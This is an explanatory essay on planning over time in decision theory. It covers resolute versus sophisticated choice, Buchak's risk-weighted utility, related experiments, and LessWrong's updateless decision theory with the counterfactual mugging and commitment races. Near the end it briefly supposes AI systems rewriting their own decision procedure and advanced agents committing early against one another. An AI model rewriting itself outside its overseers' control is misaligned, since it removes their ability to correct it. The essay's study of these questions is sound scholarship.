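
### Choosing against one's preference

Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, doubt that resolute choice makes sense on the usual reading of a decision tree. At a choice point, the agent is free to act on her preferences at the time. If she prefers the $2,400, all things considered, it is unclear what it would mean for her to choose the gamble. She may care about keeping her commitments, but then her description of the outcomes should include that. She would then prefer the gamble and would not need a special theory. Steele and Stefánsson suggest that defenders of resolute choice may have a different problem in mind, in which the later "choice points"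 are not really free choices.

The objection is more damaging to McClennen than to Machina. McClennen's chooser carries out a plan that he would reject if he were starting afresh, whereas Machina's chooser still prefers the gamble after the announcement, because his preferences take account of the risk he has already run. A critic can reply that this risk should appear in the description of the outcomes. Winning nothing after turning down a sure $2,400 may be worse than just winning nothing, because of the regret. If the outcomes are described that way, the Allais preferences need not violate independence. But Steele and Stefánsson point out that the same method can excuse any violation of expected utility theory.

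They also hold that the advice for Ulysses is the same under resolute choice, because the Sirens change his attitudes. The ticket holder's attitudes towards money and risk are the same before and after the announcement, so he has some reason to treat his earlier judgement as still his own. Lotito also applies resolute choice to the potential addict, even though addiction changes what the addict wants.

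The philosopher David Gauthier, who also defended resolute choice, argued in the 1990s that a person should keep to a plan only while she expects to do better by it than if she had never adopted it. The urn plan passes this test after the coin toss, because she is a dollar better off than if she had accepted the first option. The plan to gamble instead of exchanging the lottery ticket fails it when the number is low, if judged by fresh preferences. Gauthier's test therefore supports resoluteness only where both the earlier and the later self gain.

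Wlodek Rabinowicz required that a plan be "performable", meaning that the person has no reason to depart from it once she has begun. In *Justifying Rational Choice*, Verbeek gives the resolute chooser's reply that the best plan fails this requirement only if she must treat each choice as new, which is the separability condition she rejects. The requirement therefore can't be used against her without assuming separability, but the reply gives no independent reason to reject separability.

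The practical argument, that resoluteness is rational because resolute people do better, is supposed to supply that reason. Verbeek disputes the inference. Following the philosopher David Velleman, he argues that people need a standard of rational choice before they can choose a method of choosing by its results. He concludes that naive, sophisticated and resolute planning can each be acceptable in the right circumstances.

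### Briggs and Buchak on what is available

The philosopher Lara Buchak has defended a theory that permits the Allais preferences, called risk-weighted expected utility. List the outcomes of a gamble from worst, x₁, to best. Its value is then

u(x₁) + r(p₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + r(p₃)[u(x₃) − u(x₂)] + …

where p₂ is the probability of getting x₂ or better, p₃ is the probability of getting x₃ or better, and so on. The function r represents the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², an even chance of 0 or 100 units of utility is worth 25 instead of 50, because the person gives more weight to the worse outcome. The ticket holder's rule has the same form, with r(p) = 0.9p for every p below 1 and utility equal to money.

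Buchak claimed that such people could act rationally over time by being either sophisticated or resolute. Briggs objected that being sophisticated does not make them rational over time, using a case that can be adapted to the second lottery. Suppose the official pays the ticket holder $5 if he agrees to hear the announcement before choosing. He predicts that he would then take the $2,400, which makes the offer worth $739.40 to him. Refusing the $5 and committing himself to the gamble is worth $742.50, so he prefers to refuse. But if he had accepted the $5 and gambled anyway, he would have been $5 better off whichever ticket he held.

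Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, agrees that it is irrational to choose a strategy when another available strategy would turn out better whatever happens. But she denies that the better strategy is available to a sophisticated chooser, because there is no single time at which he can choose both to take the $5 and to gamble. Briggs replies that the strategy is available because the chooser can perform each action when its time comes.

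For Buchak, whether an agent should be sophisticated depends on what an agent is. If a person is a series of selves who each decide separately, the present self can influence later ones with rewards or penalties but can't choose for them. Sophisticated choice then makes sense, and the better strategy is unavailable. If the agent is the whole person over time, he can carry out the better strategy, but he then has no reason to treat his own later choice as fixed, and should be resolute. She sees no plausible view on which he should be sophisticated and is also to blame for missing the better strategy.

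Buchak compares a person's successive selves to two people whose separate choices lead to a result that both dislike. On the standard view neither has acted irrationally, because each did the best he could given what the other would do. This defends the ticket holder against the charge of irrationality, but it would equally excuse the film-goer, or anyone else whose selves work against each other, so it gives no particular support to Buchak's theory of risk. She accepts that anyone who insists on sophisticated choice and thinks it irrational to end up with a dominated strategy must reject her theory. She thinks resolute choice may be the best option if the selves of one person have a unity that separate people lack.

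### What people do in experiments

An experimenter cannot always tell naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers apart by what they choose. In the second lottery, the naive and sophisticated choosers both take the $2,400 after the announcement. Before it, the naive chooser, who expects to gamble, would pay up to $742.50 for the ticket, while the sophisticated chooser would pay up to $734.40. The resolute chooser would also pay up to $742.50, but would then gamble.

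Hey and Lotito (2009), in *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated*, recorded participants' decisions and valuations. Most participants appeared to be naive or resolute, with slightly more naive than resolute, and very few appeared sophisticated.

Hey and Panaccione (2009), in *Myopic, Naive, Resolute or Sophisticated*, used a different design and got different results. Their participants decided twice how to allocate a sum of money, with a chance event in between. Most were resolute, a significant minority were sophisticated, and few were naive or myopic. Both experiments found many resolute people, which is some evidence that people can keep to a plan they would not choose afresh. The proportions of naive and sophisticated people differed between the experiments, so they may depend heavily on the task.

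### Plans made before the data arrive

Researchers face the same problem when they choose a rule for acting on data they have not yet seen. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, examine a popular kind of rule called minimax regret. Regret is how far a choice falls short of the best one, and the rule makes the largest expected regret as small as possible.

In one of their examples, 550 of 1,000 people succeed with one treatment and 99 of 100 succeed with another. The rule multiplies the number of people given each treatment by the amount by which its success rate exceeds one half. This gives 50 for the first and 49 for the second, so the rule selects the first. Most people who saw the data would select the second, because its success rate is 44 percentage points higher. To justify the rule's choice at that stage, they would have to believe the treatments differ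 by only about 2.3 points.

The example is extreme, because a fair coin would almost never assign 1,000 people to one treatment and 100 to the other, but Lim and Park found milder cases in data from an experiment in Saudi Arabia. The experiment tested whether correcting men's beliefs about other men's views made them more willing to sign their wives up for a job-matching service. In one subgroup, the rule advised against giving the correction, even though seven of the 30 men who received it signed up, compared with one of the 16 who did not.

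They propose rules for a sophisticated researcher, who adopts a rule she will still endorse when she sees the results. One of their axioms, a form of separability, requires that what the rule prescribes for one set of data not depend on what it prescribes for another. The treatment example makes this condition attractive, though it may also show that minimax regret was a poor basis for a plan. Someone who starts with a single set of probabilities, updates them by Bayes' rule and maximises expected utility never faces the conflict, because the rule she would commit to in advance is also the one she would follow step by step.

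Yanç (2026) shows in *The Price of Relearning* that people who work with a range of probabilities can end up choosing against their own plans even without a strange rule. A planner thinks the chance of high demand is between 0.3 and 0.7, and judges each option by its worst case. She expects a signal that is four times as likely to be favourable if demand is high as if it is low. If it is favourable, updating both ends of her range gives about 0.63 to 0.90. A risky option that pays 1 if demand is high and loses 1 if it is low would then be worth about 0.26 in the worst case, so she plans to take a safe 0.3 instead. But when the favourable signal arrives, she builds a new range of 0.7 to 0.9 around her best estimate of 0.8. The risky option is now worth 0.4 in the worst case, so she takes it.

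Yanç proves that commitment and step-by-step planning agree in every finite problem of this kind only if two conditions hold. The first is that choosing the worst case separately at each point must give the same values as choosing it once for the whole tree. The second is that any range the planner builds later must give the same worst-case values as her original range does once updated on the evidence. The planner in the example breaks the second condition, and would do so even if she met the first.

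## From 2009: updateless agents and the demand not to need commitments

An agent who follows Bayes' rule and maximizes expected utility is sure to stick to her best plan only if nothing on one branch of the decision tree depends on what she would do on another. In 2009, contributors to LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, began discussing cases where this condition fails. In their main example, the agent's tastes never change and her attitude to risk is ordinary, but sophisticated choice earns her nothing, while another method would earn $450 on average.

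### Counterfactual mugging

The example comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Martín Soto, who has worked on decision theory for AI, later retold it with smaller sums. An honest and reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If the coin lands tails, the predictor gives her $1,000 only if it expects she would have paid on heads.

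Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

½ × (−$100) + ½ × $1,000 = $450,

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Once she has seen heads, paying costs her $100 and gains her nothing. Nesov stipulates that the offer is unique, so she can't be paying for the sake of later rounds.

The predictor does not have to be perfect. If it is right with probability q whichever policy she has, paying is worth 500q − 50 and refusing is worth 500(1 − q), so paying is the better policy whenever q is above 0.55.

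A sophisticated chooser who hears about the game in advance first predicts that she would keep her $100 if the coin landed heads. The predictor will see this too, so she would get nothing on tails, and the game is worth nothing to her. She would spend up to $450 on a device that forced her to pay on heads. Nesov suggests a contract under which she forfeits $1,000 to a third party if she refuses to pay. A naive chooser also ends up with nothing, but he expects $450 and sees no need for the contract.

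Whether she wants the device can depend on when she can buy it. Suppose the predictor has already made its prediction, but the coin has not yet landed. Causal decision theory evaluates an act by its effects. Binding herself now can't change the prediction, so on this theory it only adds an even chance of losing $100. Evidential decision theory evaluates an act by what she should expect if she learns she will do it. On this theory she still wants the device, because buying it is evidence that the predictor expects her to pay. Once she has seen heads, she should keep the money on both theories.

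One of Nesov's readers proposed a more ordinary version. While you are out, a friend spends $100 of his own on a ticket for you that has an even chance of winning $10,000. It loses, and he asks for his $100 back. Many people would repay him, partly to keep his friendship. He might also have given the winnings even to someone who would never have repaid him. The original case is harder because there is no friendship to keep and the prize depends on the agent's willingness to pay.

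### Wei Dai's proposal

A few months later, Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) described an agent that pays without a commitment device. Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision program, which receives its memories and observations as input and must return an output. The program considers what would follow from each output it could return for that input. A predictor that can work out what the program does will respond to the same output, so the program's answer on heads also affects what happens on tails.

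Dai works through the example with Nesov's larger prize of $10,000 and an agent that starts with $100. If the agent pays on heads, it ends with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050. If it refuses, it ends with $100 either way. When it sees heads, it pays because it makes the same calculation it would have made before the toss, without reducing the probability of tails to zero.

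*Timeline of decision theory* notes that the name "updateless decision theory" came after the post. An updateless agent chooses the policy that is best according to its starting beliefs, where a policy is a rule that assigns an action to every possible observation. It then follows that policy whatever it observes.

Such an agent can still respond to evidence. In another of Dai's examples, an urn holds five red and five white balls, and the agent has to state the probability of red before each draw. The more probability it gave to the colour drawn, the better it scores. The best policy is to say ½ at first and 4/9 after one red ball, as an agent using Bayes' rule would. The two kinds of agent can differ when the outcome on one branch depends on what the agent would do on another.

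The first version chose each output separately, a fault Dai corrected in 2010. Suppose an agent sees how a coin has landed and chooses between $10 and $20, but gets nothing if it would have chosen differently had the coin landed the other way. Under the first version, the agent takes $10 if it expects that it would have taken $10 in the other case. The corrected version compares whole policies and takes $20 however the coin lands.

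Updateless agents can also carry out threats that backward induction rules out. Suppose Bob can steal $10 from Alice, and it would cost her $30 to hunt him down. By backward induction, she would let the theft go, so he steals and she loses $10. If retaliators suffer such a theft only one time in ten, a policy of retaliating costs Alice 0.1 × $40 = $4 on average. An updateless Alice therefore retaliates, which violates subgame perfection because she would do better to let the theft go once it has happened.

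An agent that updates might pay the predictor for a different reason. If the predictor runs a detailed simulation of her, she may not know whether she is the real person on heads or the simulation whose choice decides the prize on tails. If she thinks these equally likely and cares about the real person's money, paying is again worth $450 on average. This argument doesn't apply if the predictor uses a method that doesn't simulate her experiences, such as consulting a record of her character.

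### Is a wish for commitment a fault?

In 2024, Soto described causal and evidential decision theory as dynamically unstable because agents who follow them want to commit to paying but refuse once they see heads. He thought this showed the agent's earlier and later selves working against one another. Sylvester Kollin, who posts on LessWrong as SMK, objected that a sophisticated chooser would refuse to pay and still be dynamically consistent. She never planned to pay, so she doesn't abandon a plan when she keeps her money.

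Soto replied that he meant something else by stability. He calls a theory dynamically stable if agents who follow it always act as its resolute version would require, so that they never need commitments. Kollin answered that this "sounds a bit question-begging" and asked whether instability in this sense was a problem. Sophisticated choice fails Soto's test by definition, since the test takes resolute behaviour as the standard. Soto still needs a reason to think that agents reason badly when, like Ulysses, they want a binding device because they foresee what they would do without it.

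Dai tried to state the charge without relying on the word "commitment". He noted that one could dispute whether a sophisticated chooser wants to commit at all, since she knows a mere resolution would be futile. He asked instead whether an agent that could rewrite itself to use any decision theory would keep its current one. Before the toss, a sophisticated chooser would rewrite herself into an agent that pays. Dai said sophisticated choice therefore seems to lack what he called "self-endorsement".

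Kollin compared this with a test that philosophers call self-recommendation. A decision theory passes if someone who uses it to choose a decision theory is permitted to choose that same theory. He agreed that sophisticated choice might undermine itself in this way, but thought the answer could depend on how one interprets sophisticated and resolute choice. These tests are fairer to sophisticated choice than Soto's because they use its own standards, but their results still depend on when the agent applies them. After seeing heads, for example, the sophisticated chooser has no wish to become someone who pays.

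The results also depend on which predictors the agent expects to meet. Nesov's readers imagined a second predictor, who gives $1,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay the first. If the agent will meet the second predictor with probability p and the first otherwise, a policy of paying the first is worth $450(1 − p) and a policy of refusing is worth $1,000p. Paying is the better policy only if p is below 9/29, or about 31 per cent, so she should rewrite herself as someone who pays only in that case. An updateless agent who gave the second predictor a higher probability than that at the outset would also refuse.

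Even an agent that wants to rewrite itself may not want to become fully updateless. If an agent that follows causal decision theory rewrites itself on Monday, the change can affect a prediction made on Tuesday but not one made on Sunday. It therefore has a reason to become an agent that pays the Tuesday predictor and refuses the Sunday one, whereas Dai's agent would pay both.

Philosophers had already debated whether a need for commitment counts against a theory. In 2004, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne described cases in which people who follow standard decision theory and cannot bind themselves make disastrous sequences of choices. They defended the theory by arguing that a decision rule is not at fault if it leads to disaster only for people who cannot bind themselves. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, argued that this defence has surprising implications for other debates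 and suggested rejecting it. He also described cohesive decision theory, which tells a person to follow the complete strategy that was best according to her initial beliefs, so she does not need a device to make her pay.

### Keeping a plan and choosing a standpoint

Cohesive and updateless agents resemble McClennen's resolute chooser. Kendiukhov (2026), in *The Entangled Dimensions of Decision Theory*, explains the difference by separating three questions that a decision theory has to answer:

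1. How good is a given gamble?
2. Which gamble should the agent associate with each action or policy? Causal and evidential decision theory disagree about this.
3. How should choices made before and after receiving information fit together?

Resoluteness and updatelessness both bear on the third question. A resolute agent updates her beliefs but still does what she had planned. An updateless agent ranks policies as she would have ranked them before the observation. In Nesov's original story, the agent first hears of the game after the coin has landed, so she has no earlier plan to keep.

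| Chooser | Hears before the toss | Can also buy a binding device | First hears after heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Plans to pay, then refuses | Sees no need for it | Refuses |
| Sophisticated | Expects to refuse, and does | Would give up to $450 for it | Refuses |
| Resolute | Plans to pay, and pays | Doesn't need it | Has no plan to keep |
| Updateless | Pays | Doesn't need it | Pays |

The last column relies on a strict reading of resoluteness. Kollin finds McClennen unclear about whether resoluteness is an ability to make commitments to oneself or a way of taking the whole decision tree into account. An agent who is resolute in the second sense might ask what she would have planned, which makes her more like an updateless agent.

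Resolute choice is also more permissive, because it does not require a person to maximise expected utility according to her starting beliefs. The lottery-ticket holder can have Allais preferences and still be resolute, but an updateless agent as Dai described it could not have those preferences.

An updateless agent might refuse to pay if it valued gambles in another way. Kendiukhov calculates how large the prize on tails must be to make paying $100 on heads worthwhile. It must be more than $100 for an agent who maximises expected money, and more than $300 for one who uses Buchak's risk-weighted rule with r(p) = p². With a prize of $200, the two agents would disagree about paying even if both judged the policy from before the toss.

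These similarities led to an argument over who had the idea first. Sami Petersen said that supporters of updatelessness seemed unaware of academic versions dating back to the early 1990s. Kollin named resolute choice and cohesive decision theory, and said the latter was essentially updateless causal or evidential decision theory, depending on the version. He also quoted the philosopher Hilary Greaves, who found it unclear whether the LessWrong theories were a genuine competitor to the standard ones.

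Dai accepted the comparison with Meacham but replied that earlier writers had only parts of his proposal. His agent also treats its choice as the output of a computation, so it takes account of every copy or predictor whose behaviour depends on that computation. Meacham's theory doesn't include this. Dai seems right that the combination was new, but Petersen and Kollin are right that earlier work already had the part that matters most for planning over time, ranking policies by one's starting beliefs.

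### The risk of trusting one's starting beliefs

Soto's main purpose in 2024 was to warn that updatelessness has problems of its own. In one variation on the mugging, the predictor uses the trillionth digit of pi instead of a coin, and asks for money if the digit is even. An agent who has no idea what the digit is would want to commit to paying. If she later calculates it and lets the answer affect her decision, she loses the benefit of the policy of paying. But she can't ignore every mathematical result, because she needs mathematics to act well in other situations.

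The problem is worse when two such agents meet. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. Say that going straight while the other swerves is worth 1, swerving is worth 0, and a crash is worth −5 to each driver. A driver who waits to see what the other does, and swerves if she has to, gives the other a reason to go straight. Suppose a driver believes that if she commits to going straight, the other will swerve with 90 per cent probability. Committing then has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4. If both drivers start with this belief and commit at once, they crash.

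Each agent may also want to commit before thinking further, because thinking could reveal that the other has already committed. Soto calls the result a commitment race. An agent that committed after three seconds of thought would be relying on very poor beliefs, and might never revise its decision.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, disagreed with this picture of an updateless agent as afraid of information. He held that an updateless agent learns freely and responds to what it learns as its past self would have wanted. In his view, it should never need to stay ignorant unless another agent punishes it for knowing something and is itself worse off for doing so.

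Soto agreed that an updateless agent can let its actions depend on what it learns. But the agent must use its starting beliefs to decide which information its actions will depend on, and those beliefs may be wrong. Agents with different starting beliefs may choose incompatible policies. Yudkowsky's reply answers the charge that updateless agents avoid information, but gives no reason to expect their policies to be compatible.

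Another reply was that a driver facing someone committed to going straight should sometimes go straight too. With the payoffs above, if she does so more than one time in six, the committed driver does worse on average than if he had swerved. Foreseeing this discourages him from bullying her. Soto answered that the other driver may have a different idea of a fair outcome and may punish her for insisting on hers.

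Another suggestion was that an agent be updateless about observations but not about the results of its own calculations. It would pay when the predictor uses a coin toss, but refuse when the predictor uses a digit of pi that the agent has already worked out. It would then have no reason to avoid thinking. Soto doubted that one could always separate the two kinds of information, and worried that other agents would not follow the same rule. The compromise would still remove one incentive to commit early, but the agent would give up some profitable policies.

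### Whether to pay and whether to build agents that pay

Kollin complained that LessWrong discussions often conflate the questions of what is rational, what kind of AI people should build and what advanced agents will do, although the answers may differ.

He had not seen a good case that paying is rational. Many philosophers deny that the rational choice is the one that leaves the people who make it richest. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz discusses a predictor that puts $1 million in a transparent box only if it expects the person to leave behind a second box containing $1,000. People who take only the first box usually leave with $1 million, and people who take both usually leave with $1,000. Schwarz still holds that taking both is rational, because it always yields $1,000 more than taking only the first. On this view, the predictor rewards irrationality, and someone could wish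 to be irrational yet have no reason to act irrationally once the boxes are in front of her. The same reasoning supports keeping the $100.

Even Dai is not sure that he would pay. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), he doubted whether the updateless approach was "even on the right track". One of his worries is about values that refer to oneself or to the present, which philosophers call indexical. A person who has seen heads may care only about what happens to her, and not about a version of herself who saw tails. Dai's theory requires her values to stay fixed whatever she observes. Present bias is also indexical, because it favors whatever time is now, so the theory assumes away the conflict that troubled Strotz.

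Dai was more confident that people should build AI systems that pay. A system that would prefer to use a different decision theory has a reason to rewrite itself, which could be dangerous. People can also choose an AI's values, so they could leave out indexical ones. In *Coherent Care*, Demski (2026) argues carefully for the approach without calling it perfect, and thinks people who see no appeal in it are missing something. Soto's examples count against building such agents, at least if they would commit themselves early and then meet others that had done the same. Kollin said he had no answer to this question.

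Whether advanced agents will become updateless depends partly on how well they can predict one another, since an agent gains nothing from a policy of paying if the predictor is only guessing. Soto also considered which agents would last. He compared updateless agents to gamblers who stake everything on a favourable bet. In his comparison, agents that update are like gamblers who stake less and survive their losses. But they may lose most of their resources to others who exploit them. He thought it less than 50 per cent likely that most superintelligent agents would settle on the same degree of updatelessness.
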